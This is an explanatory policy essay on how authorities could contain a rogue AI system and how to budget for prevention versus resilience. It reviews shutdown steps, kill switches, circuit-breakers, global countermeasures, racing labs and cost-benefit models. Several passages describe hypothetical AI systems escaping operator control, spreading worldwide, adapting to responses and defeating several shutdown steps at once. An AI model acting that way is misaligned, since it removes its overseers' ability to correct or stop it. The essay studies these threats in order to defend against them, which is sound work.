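Officials who have decided to stop an AI system may not be able to do it quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running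 in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid.

Colgan and colleagues describe six steps for stopping a failure: monitoring, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, compulsory disconnection from networks, and finally cutting power. They point out that a capable hostile system could cause several steps to fail together, so the steps are not six independent chances to stop a failure.

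They think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. A less dangerous system wouldn't justify a shutdown, and in a civilisational emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They also think cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. Their finding covers American law and facilities that serve models to users, so another country might be able to act faster. Recent proposals for an AI "kill switch" mostly concern who should have the power to order a shutdown. On this evidence, funding work on how to carry one out would shorten the response more than funding work on who can order it.

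According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), officials giving an order would also have to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls the equipment, how to reach them, and how to check that the action worked. A narrow action, such as disconnecting one chip, does little collateral damage but requires precise knowledge. Disconnecting a whole data centre requires less knowledge but disrupts everyone else who uses it. Officials can therefore spend less time locating a system if they accept more damage from the shutdown.

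That trade is worth making only if the harm it prevents is large enough. Let g be the chance that the alarm is genuine, q the chance that the shutdown works, H the harm still to come and K the damage the shutdown does. Officials who care about expected loss should act if

g × q × H > K

If a national network shutdown would cost $100 billion, the alarm has a 50 percent chance of being genuine, and the shutdown has a 10 percent chance of working, then H, the harm a working shutdown would prevent, has to exceed $2 trillion to justify it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler threshold, which is to use a drastic measure once the damage to society is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. In this example that would be about $100 billion, which is far too low if the measure will probably fail. This threshold also counts damage already done,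 which a shutdown can't undo.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's main distinction is between circuit-breakers and escalating measures, two ways of containing a failure. A circuit-breaker is automatic, set up beforehand and easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Officials apply escalating measures deliberately. They start with a small step, such as isolating one system, move to harsher ones if necessary, and keep each in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

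He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, because breaking the connection between them stops the trouble. He recommends escalation against a hostile system, because the system will adapt to whatever people do and an automatic reset would let it continue.

On the speed test, a circuit-breaker reduces decision time to almost nothing, but its false alarms can be expensive. Suppose a breaker on a company's agents trips by mistake once a month, at $10,000 a time, and stops a $1 million failure once every two years. The false alarms cost $120,000 a year, and the breaker prevents an average of $500,000 in losses a year. False alarms could be much more expensive on a national power grid. If a mistaken shutdown cost $1 trillion, even one a century would cost an average of $10 billion a year. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers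 generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, except perhaps with extreme thresholds.

Escalation brings back delays because each step needs approval from a higher level of government, and an AI system is the adversary most likely to use that time. The steps are modelled on the escalation ladders that nuclear strategists drew up during the Cold War. The harm from the response also keeps growing after the system has been contained, because networks or power may have to stay off until officials are sure it is safe to restore them.

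Another gap in the scheme is that choosing between a breaker and escalation requires knowing whether the failure is an accident or an attack, and the players in RAND's exercises couldn't tell. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of measure needs more work. Cheap automatic breakers on individual companies' systems are still worth buying early, because they can stop either kind of failure in its first minutes while people find out which it is.

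### After a system has spread worldwide

Response looks weakest at the last stage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a system threatening humanity has already spread around the world, or soon will. It assesses three things the United States might do alone, at short notice and with global effect: damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet, or release another AI to fight the first.

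A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronic equipment. But one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how much. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and nobody could know in advance how much equipment it would destroy. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, and people would lose the electricity and communications they needed for any further response.

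Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services, and parts of the network would probably keep running because there are so many alternative routes. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, though the system would probably keep spreading. Building an AI to hunt another AI is a speculative idea, and people might lose control of the hunting AI too.

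Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation is therefore even more important. His reasoning is strong for the case he chose but has little bearing on earlier stages. He deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres. If the loss event is defined as a rogue system spreading worldwide, his findings imply that late damage limitation has a low return and that containing a system before it spreads, which counts as preventing that event, is more valuable.

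### Losses that no reaction can stop

Some harm is complete as soon as it begins. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model AI agents in the financial system and prove that if an irreversible event happens in a single jump, and monitors can't affect its timing, then the probability of catastrophe is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. That probability depends only on the rate at which such events occur.

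With a constant rate of λ a year, for example, the chance of at least one such event within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure over ten years is 9.5 percent, regardless of the quality of the monitoring. Halving the rate lowers that chance to 4.9 percent.

Because the theorem assumes that nobody can intercept the event and nothing can reverse it, it's unsurprising that reacting doesn't help. It is harder to tell which real events meet those assumptions, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Releasing a payment that nobody can recall might meet them, but not if the bank held every large payment for an hour, because a monitor would then have time to stop it. A planner can use the result to find actions that are both instantaneous and irreversible, and then either add a delay or prevent the agent from taking them.

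The result also doesn't favour every kind of prevention. Nagaraj and Lee mean structural prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take the catastrophic action. They argue that this keeps working however capable attackers become, whereas detection has to keep improving. Stix and colleagues similarly advise considering every action a tool would make possible before giving an AI system access to it. Alignment training is also prevention, but it makes the system less inclined to take the catastrophic action without removing its ability to do so. Its effect could disappear in the next model, so the theorem supports limits on access more strongly than it supports alignment research.

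The theorem also concerns only the probability of the event. Reserves and backups can still reduce the damage from a loss that is instantaneous but not total. Because they can't reduce the irrecoverable part of the tail, money spent on that part has to go to lowering λ.

### Measures that don't depend on speed

Stored food, manual controls and backups in another building don't depend on anyone detecting a failure or making decisions while it is happening, so they can reduce the loss whether the failure takes nine seconds or nine months. But they have to last long enough, since a two-week reserve is of limited use in a three-month outage. These different requirements are the best reason to estimate the returns on resilience and emergency response separately, although both limit damage.

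Gruetzemacher argues for resilience because it is more tractable than slowing AI down or solving alignment. The gap between resilience and alignment has narrowed, since training against common failures is now cheap and, like resilience work, can begin immediately. The gap is still wide for dangers that nobody can yet measure, because stored food has a known use even then, while another alignment experiment may not help.

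The political half of the claim is less convincing, because the record so far suggests that resilience work is easy to postpone as well as easy to start. Researchers have studied for years how to feed people after a global catastrophe, yet Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their findings. Governments may be more willing to act if they come to see resilience as a competitive advantage, as Jackson argues they should.

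Resilience can also speed up a response. In the earlier example, a $100 billion shutdown was worth ordering only if officials expected more than $2 trillion of further harm. If reserves and backup systems cut its cost to $50 billion, the threshold falls to $1 trillion. If the expected harm doubles every 12 hours, officials could justify the order 12 hours sooner.

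## When many actors build and use AI

Suppose ten companies are developing advanced AI, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 billion. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

and the expected loss is about $9.6 billion. If one developer removes its own risk entirely, the other nine still have theirs, and the chance falls only to 8.6 percent. That saves the world about $0.9 billion. A society that can halve the damage, whichever company causes it, saves $4.8 billion. Halving the damage could therefore cost five times as much as one company's perfect safety programme and still be as good a purchase.

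Prevention can do better than limiting the damage, however, if a rule binds all ten developers. If the rule cuts each developer's risk to 0.1 percent, the total chance of failure falls to 1 percent and the expected loss to $1 billion, far below the $4.8 billion that remains after halving the damage. A rule that only halves each developer's risk does almost as well as halving the damage.

The developers may not adopt such a measure voluntarily. Suppose each would bear $5 billion of the loss and could remove its own risk for $200 million. A developer acting alone would refuse, because it would save itself only about $46 million, with nearly all the benefit going to other people. If a rule made all ten pay, each would gain, avoiding an expected loss of $478 million for its $200 million. A promise to pay wouldn't be enough, because even after nine had paid, the tenth would save only $50 million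 by joining them.

### The cost of racing

Competition adds a reason to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win the market. Each lab also takes into account only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

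Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered this figure by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would accept it only if the reduction were at least 0.083, 33 times as much. In the main calculation, racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

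The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is an estimate. Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is easier to trust, because it follows mainly from the other labs remaining free to race.

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms left companies to police themselves, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it is closer to ten promises than to a rule. The audits could still help if they led every lab to do more safety work. In Gan's model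 of three labs, requiring each to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by racing faster.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race often chose unsafe development even when it carried the highest private risk, and those who were behind chose it more often. Companies, which have boards and lawyers, may behave differently from volunteers, but the result suggests that increasing the risk to developers who act unsafely may not be enough to stop a race.

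### Who gets the benefit

Preventing a disaster at its source is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits, including people who contributed nothing, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. But many resilience measures directly benefit whoever takes them. For example, a hospital that trains its staff to work without AI protects its own patients, and it doesn't need an agreement with other hospitals to do so.

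Some damage limitation is a public good too. Schmidt, Robledo and Lohse (2007), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give fire departments and lighthouses as examples of goods that protect a whole community by making losses smaller or less likely. National food reserves and the means to shut down a runaway system, like fire departments, limit losses for a whole community. Some prevention is private, however. For example, a company that stops its agents from deleting its own database gets most of the benefit. Markets undersupply measures that mainly protect other people, which include most prevention of global disasters and much damage limitation.

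Even an organization's own resilience can depend on others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with excellent manual procedures would have the same problem if its suppliers could not work without AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for companies and governments to work on resilience at the same time.

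### When failures spread between companies

Companies that use AI can also harm one another. Suppose each company in a group has a 10 percent chance that its agent starts a failure, and any failure spreads to the whole group and costs each company $10 million.

| Companies in the group | Chance that a company suffers the loss | What it saves by removing its own risk | What it saves by halving its own damage |
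|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.00 million | $0.50 million |
| 2 | 19% | $0.90 million | $0.95 million |
| 10 | 65% | $0.39 million | $3.26 million |

An isolated company gains more from removing its own risk than from halving its damage. In a group of ten, it gains eight times as much from halving its damage as from removing its own risk, because a failure will probably reach it from one of the other nine anyway. A company among careless ones is therefore right to buy backups. But if all ten companies reason this way, none of them removes the source of the failures.

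Kunreuther and Muermann (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2008, analyze the case of two. If p is the other company's chance of starting a failure and L is the loss, the benefit of lowering one's own chance by a small amount is proportional to

- L for an isolated company
- (1 − p)L for a company with a neighbour
- 2(1 − p)L for the two companies together

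The factor 1 − p appears because a company's prevention is wasted whenever its neighbour's failure would have reached it anyway. When p is below one half, the pair should do more prevention than an isolated company would, but each does less. Ordinary moral hazard does not explain this, because Kunreuther and Muermann assume that insurers can see every precaution and price it fairly.

The incentive weakens further as the number of unprotected neighbours grows, and Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that in some situations it approaches zero. But the incentive can strengthen as neighbours become safer. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, studied computers that infect one another. If protection only stops a computer from catching a virus directly, it becomes more valuable as others adopt it, and adoption can reach a tipping point. If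 protection also blocks infection from neighbours, it becomes less valuable as others adopt it, and people free-ride. Retraining a company's own agents resembles the first kind of protection, so a regulator or large customer might need to persuade only some of the companies before the rest found it worthwhile.

Kunreuther and Muermann also consider making each company liable for the failures it spreads. Its incentive then becomes L + (1 − p)L. With p at 10 percent, that is 1.9L, about double the previous 0.9L and slightly above the ideal 1.8L. It exceeds the ideal because the company gets full credit for preventing losses that its neighbour would sometimes have caused anyway. This approach assumes that courts can trace the failure to its source and that the company can pay.

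Another solution is to have one organisation bear everyone's losses. Kunreuther and Muermann cite a study of Swiss buildings insurance, in which 19 cantons had a state monopoly and seven had competing insurers. The monopolies charged 70 percent less for very similar cover, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates. The cantons may have differed in other ways, but the theory predicts the higher spending on prevention, since a monopoly also insures the neighbours.

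The points above concern failures that spread by accident, but attackers choose their targets. Kunreuther and Muermann note that terrorists who find one target well protected may attack another, so each target's defences put the others at greater risk, and targets can spend too much on defence. Hackers, or a hostile AI system looking for computers to run on, might behave similarly. Protecting one company would then partly shift the attack to others, whereas preventing the attack at its source would help every target.

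### How governments divide the work

A single government can repeat these mistakes internally. The economists Ihori and McGuire illustrate this with an island that floods. The islanders can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or stockpile food. Without dikes, the island floods every other year, so the islanders must save 60 tons of food each dry year to have 60 tons when it floods. With six-foot dikes, it floods every six years, and saving 12 tons each dry year is enough. With 15-foot dikes, it floods every 11 years, and six tons is enough.

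The dikes therefore make the stockpile cheaper. Now suppose one agency builds dikes and another stockpiles enough that people live as comfortably in flood years as in dry ones. If the dike agency considers only how much worse off people are in flood years, it stops building because it sees nothing to prevent. It has overlooked the cost of the stockpile, which rises as floods become more frequent. Ihori and McGuire call this a self-inflicted moral hazard and conclude that, without coordination, damage limitation completely displaces prevention.

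The paper also claims that governments generally give too much attention to damage limitation, but it bases this on a model, not a study of budgets. The model also suits floods better than the worst AI disasters. No reserve could make people as well off after a permanent loss of control as before it, so an agency responsible for prevention would always have a reason to act. The warning is useful for recoverable losses, and the remedy is easy. An office that tests AI models should count the money that safer models would save the office that pays for emergency reserves.

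Cooperation between countries is harder. Ihori and McGuire assume that people become less risk-averse as they get richer, in which case a richer country may want to spend less on both lowering the risk of attack and preparing to limit the damage. If one ally spends more, the other is safer, which is like being richer, so it cuts its own spending. The first ally then has to spend even more. Eventually each kind of security comes from only one country, and there is too little security overall. The allies may at least specialise. Ihori and McGuire suggest that in the US-Japan alliance, the US mainly lowers the risk of attack and Japan mainly prepares to limit the damage.

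AI may lead countries to a similar division, because only a few have leading developers within their borders. The others can press for treaties, but they are roughly in the position of the single company among ten. Most countries could sensibly spend mainly on resilience, even if the best split for the world put more into prevention.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that resilience is a competitive advantage by distinguishing the sprint to develop advanced AI systems from the marathon of using them. The winner of the marathon is whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson finds that the main American, Chinese and European strategies all mention managing AI risk, but none treats it as a source of national advantage.

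Jackson imagines a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but whose AI incidents cost 5 percent less. If AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and incidents cost the winner $95 billion a year, the winner gains $5 billion a year. The runner-up's incidents cost $90.25 billion, so it gains $9.75 billion. If the runner-up starts three years late, its total gain passes the winner's a little over six years after the winner began. If incidents instead cost the winner $103 billion a year, the winner loses money every year, while the runner-up makes a small gain.

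These results depend on costs being close to benefits. If incidents cost the winner only $20 billion a year, the same 5 percent advantage is worth $1 billion a year, and a runner-up that started three years late would need 243 years to catch up. Resilience also costs money. In the example with $95 billion in costs, a resilience programme costing $4.75 billion a year would cancel the whole advantage.

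Jackson's illustration keeps both countries' costs constant and leaves out the extremes of abundance and extinction. In practice, the winner might use its lead to improve its resilience, or to keep the runner-up from getting the technology at all. The argument gives firms and governments a selfish reason to prepare for frequent, recoverable accidents, but little reason to prevent a disaster that would end the competition for everyone or to pay for resilience that mostly protects their rivals.

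### As more developers catch up

A rule that binds every developer gets harder to enforce as the number of developers grows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

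*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens after a leading developer shows that a capability is possible. Reproducing the capability gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more people find it worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the price and deter those who were only just willing to pay, but the price keeps falling. If it fell as fast as in the GPT-3 example, a control that quadrupled the price would delay the last of these buyers by about 14 months.

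In the ten-developer example, suppose a strict rule cuts each original developer's risk to 0.1 percent, but newcomers escape the rule and each have a 1 percent risk. The table gives the expected loss from the $100 billion disaster.

| Developers | No measures | Strict rule for the original ten | Damage halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 30 | $26.0 billion | $19.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
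| 100 | $63.4 billion | $59.9 billion | $31.7 billion |

The rule works much better than halving the damage when there are ten developers, but has almost no effect when there are 100. Halving the damage isn't enough either, because the expected loss with 100 developers is still more than three times the loss for ten developers with no measures. A rule that covered all 100 would reduce the expected loss to $9.5 billion. The table probably overstates the danger from newcomers, who would often reproduce systems that the world had already adapted to.

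Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to build defences at later steps on the path to harm. For example, someone who wants to make a pathogen with AI's help still needs laboratory materials, which may stay scarce and easy to regulate for longer than the AI model does. Governments can also extend this time by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of people to watch increases.

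Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of work adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They trace harm through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation covers the last three, since measures at the first two change what AI can do or who can get it. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets.

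- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by keeping staff contact details private.
- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, for example by training staff to recognise such emails and giving few of them access to the secrets.
- Remedy reduces the impact after the secrets are gone, for example because the company had also stored false documents that would mislead the thief.

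If the loss event is the theft, avoidance and defence are prevention, and only remedy limits damage. The case for adaptation is therefore a case for measures that work no matter who built the model, and many of these lower p rather than limit damage. Adaptation also doesn't block useful work, an advantage the table leaves out. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less helpful to medical students as well as bioterrorists, while better disease surveillance hinders neither.

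### The resilience funding gap

Bengio and colleagues explain that the benefits of resilience are spread across society, which can lead each organisation to spend too little on it. They list some recent commitments:

- The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience.
- OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
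- Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.
- The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems.
- Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work such as labelling AI-generated media.

Without the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, the commitments on the list total about $67 million, or 0.2 percent of the $33.9 billion in private investment that generative AI received in 2024. But if the Foundation spent just a tenth of its pledge on resilience, that amount would be 37 times all the other commitments combined. The gap between resilience funding and private investment therefore depends mostly on how the Foundation uses its pledge.

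The list also includes some prevention, because Bengio and colleagues count measures that make a shock less likely, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as resilience. Comparing resilience spending with investment in AI also doesn't show how much to spend on resilience. In climate policy, about 27 percent of spending goes to adaptation, according to OECD figures that Bernardi and colleagues cite, but nobody chose that share as the best one. Because developers bear only part of the losses, governments could encourage more spending with tax credits, prizes or promises to buy successful products, all of which Bengio and colleagues discuss. They also warn that there is little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI, so a government might do better to pay for results than for plans.

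### Whether better protection invites more risk

One objection to damage limitation is that people who feel safer take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, who found that this happens in some settings but not others, depending on whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI developers have a strong motive because they are racing, and they control their own speed. They would surely notice an off switch that worked on their own systems, but they are unlikely to consider food reserves in another country when deciding whether to release a model.

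A developer's incentive changes only if the protection reduces its own losses. In the ten-developer example, each developer saves itself $46 million by removing its own risk. If society halves everyone's damage, including the developer's, that saving falls to $23 million, and the developer would drop a safety programme that cost $30 million. If the protection helps only other people, the developer's incentive doesn't change, because it was already ignoring their losses.

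Developers would also have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of society halving the damage. Each developer's risk would have to rise from 1 percent to about 2.1 percent to bring the expected loss back to its old level.

The objection is far stronger when some losses are permanent. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious failure is 1 percent, and one failure in ten causes a permanent loss worth $1,000 trillion. Halving the recoverable losses saves $4.5 billion, but a rise in the chance of failure from 1 percent to 1.0045 percent would wipe out that saving. Making half of the permanent losses recoverable would remain worthwhile unless the chance of failure almost doubled. A planner who worries about careless developers should therefore be most suspicious of measures that reduce only recoverable losses.

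Prevention can also lead labs to take more risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, racing labs cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by speeding up. This risk compensation is a reason to limit speed or risk directly, whichever kind of safety work a government funds.

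Countries may respond as developers do. Lohse and Robledo studied regions that join a federation that shares their losses. Pooling the risk helps them, but each region then does less to limit its own damage because it expects the others to help pay. They propose that the central government fix its payment in advance instead of letting it rise with the damage. If an international fund covered half of a country's losses from an AI disaster, the country would keep only 50 cents of every dollar of damage it prevented by preparing. If the fund paid a fixed $1 billion after any disaster above a certain size, the country would keep the whole dollar, as long as the fund could refuse to pay more when a badly prepared country asked.

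## How large the budget should be when probabilities are unknown

The starting probability of a disaster affects how large the budget should be, even though it cancels out of the rule for splitting a fixed budget. Nobody has the data to estimate that probability for a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

Break-even analysis avoids some of this difficulty. The planner starts from a programme's cost, C, and asks what would have to be true for the programme to pay. For a possible loss L with probability p,

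- prevention pays if it lowers p by at least C/L
- damage limitation pays if it lowers L by at least C/p

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion. To break even, prevention has to lower the probability of the loss by one percentage point. If that probability is 5 percent, damage limitation that costs the same has to lower the loss by $200 billion.

Those two requirements are equally demanding, since either programme has to remove a share C/(pL) of the expected loss to break even, here $10 billion out of $50 billion. Neither kind of programme is worthwhile to a risk-neutral planner if it costs more than the whole expected loss.

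A measure that lowers both the probability of a failure (p) and the resulting loss (L) is worth its cost (C) if p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ is at least C, where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the measure. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the probability from 5 to 4.5 percent and the loss from $1 trillion to $900 billion. It reduces the expected loss by $9.5 billion, slightly less than it costs, although valuing the two effects separately and adding them would give $10 billion.

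The two tests also require different knowledge. The prevention formula doesn't contain p, the probability of a disaster, so officials who disagree about the risk can still use it, but they have to judge how far a programme would reduce a probability that nobody can measure. For damage limitation, engineers may have a fair idea of what a backup system would save, but officials need to know whether p is above a certain threshold. A system that costs $10 billion and would save $200 billion in a disaster pays for itself if the disaster is at least 5 percent likely, and people who can't agree on the exact probability may still agree that it is above 5 percent.

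### How much the loss has to be worth

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND applied this kind of reasoning to AI in their October 2025 report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. According to RAND, the report explores what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Its subtitle lists AI-caused industrial accidents, "9/11s", extinction events and other incidents.

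Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs ran from millions of dollars to billions or more, and Jackson describes even the largest of these incidents as well short of a national or global catastrophe. For comparison, he cites a faulty 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which crashed Windows computers that staff then had to repair by hand. It cost US firms more than $5 billion, and the worldwide cost was about $13 billion.

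The table applies the prevention test to a $10 billion programme. The last row is based on a value of $10 million per life, the figure US regulators generally use.

| Loss event | Size of loss | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outage like CrowdStrike's | $13 billion | 77 percentage points |
| Outage ten times as costly | $130 billion | 7.7 points |
| Trillion-dollar disaster | $1 trillion | 1 point |
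| Death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

Outages can happen repeatedly, so the threshold in the first row is easier to meet than it looks. The planner should count the average number of outages prevented, and the programme pays for itself if that number is at least 0.77 over its life. That is quite possible if an outage would otherwise happen every other year.

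To be worth its cost, the $10 billion programme in the last row has to lower the chance of extinction by only about three in a million. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists experts' estimates of that chance, from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Even at 0.01 percent, the programme would be worth its cost if it removed 3 percent of the risk, so most of the disagreement about p does not affect whether to fund it.

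Unfortunately, the test also stops being very useful, because nobody could detect a change of three in a million, and a worthless programme would look the same as one that passes. Several programmes can also pass when each is tested alone, even though funding all of them would not be worthwhile. If the risk really is 0.01 percent, 34 such programmes would have to eliminate it completely between them to be worth their cost, leaving nothing for a 35th to reduce. As with the infinite expected losses in the climate debate, a large enough L makes almost any proposal look worthwhile.

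Better estimates of L would help most in the middle rows. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. If insurers priced each scenario with and without a particular set of backups, the difference would be the saving needed for the damage-limitation test. The exercise would help less with p, because insurers have no better records for estimating it than anyone else.

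### A ceiling of 37 percent

In 2002, the economists Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a security breach, a company should spend at most about 37 percent of the expected loss from a breach on preventing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the controls on a company's AI agents, such as human review and circuit-breakers.

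One simple curve shows where the figure comes from. Suppose each dollar of prevention removes the same small share, a, of whatever probability remains, so that x dollars leave a probability of p₀e^(−ax). The company should stop when the last dollar saves only one dollar. If k = ap₀L is the amount the first dollar saves, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is

ln(k)/k

The best budget, as a share of the expected loss, depends on k, the number of dollars saved by the first dollar spent. The share is zero when k is 1, because even the first dollar only breaks even. It peaks at 1/e, or 37 percent, when k is about 2.7, then falls because a small budget can prevent most of the loss when spending is very effective. If the first dollar saves $100, the best budget is under 5 percent of the expected loss. For the trillion-dollar disaster with a 5 percent probability, the best budget is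 at most about $18 billion.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a programme above the limit is "over-insuring". This conclusion is too strong for all-or-nothing research. If an alignment method costs $60 million and would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million, it is worth buying even though that is 60 percent of the loss. A risk-averse company may also have reason to exceed the limit. A company that counts only its own losses will set the limit too low for everyone else.

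### Jones's model of spending on survival

The largest proposed budgets come from putting a price on lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimated how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk by using the value of a statistical life, which regulators use for road safety and pollution. He wrote that the question had at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", as DT Next reports. The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to save one life on average. If 100 people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, that value is $10 million.

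*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) first takes the value a person places on avoiding a risk of death and applies it to everyone at once. Avoiding a one-percentage-point risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $86,000, according to Gilson, 2026). Spread over two decades, this is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. The estimate counts only what people would pay to protect themselves, so it doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

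Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If that sacrifice had removed the entire risk, it would have cost about $1.1 million per life saved, well below $10 million. The comparison shows that societies will give up a lot to avoid deaths, but the pandemic differs from AI in that people broadly knew what lockdowns would do.

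The 5 percent figure assumes that the money removes the whole one-point risk. Jones's model drops that assumption. If z is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the risk that remains is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^z

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are one half, so a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

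People should give up consumption until the last dollar is worth as much to them as the survival it buys. Jones approximates the best share of GDP as

φδ₀ × (value of life) − 1/(ξT)

with the value of life measured in years of consumption and T the number of years before the danger arrives. With a value of 120 and a T of ten years, this gives 60 percent minus 20 percent, or 40 percent of GDP. The approximation is poor for shares this large, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Solving the model without it gives about 16 percent.

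Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The removable share varied from zero to 100 percent, the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from zero to 99 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Runs where the best share is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
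| Risk of 0 to 2%, only people alive now count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, a future population of equal size also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0 to 10%, only people alive now count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is easy to justify. Gilson reports a higher figure from Jones of at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

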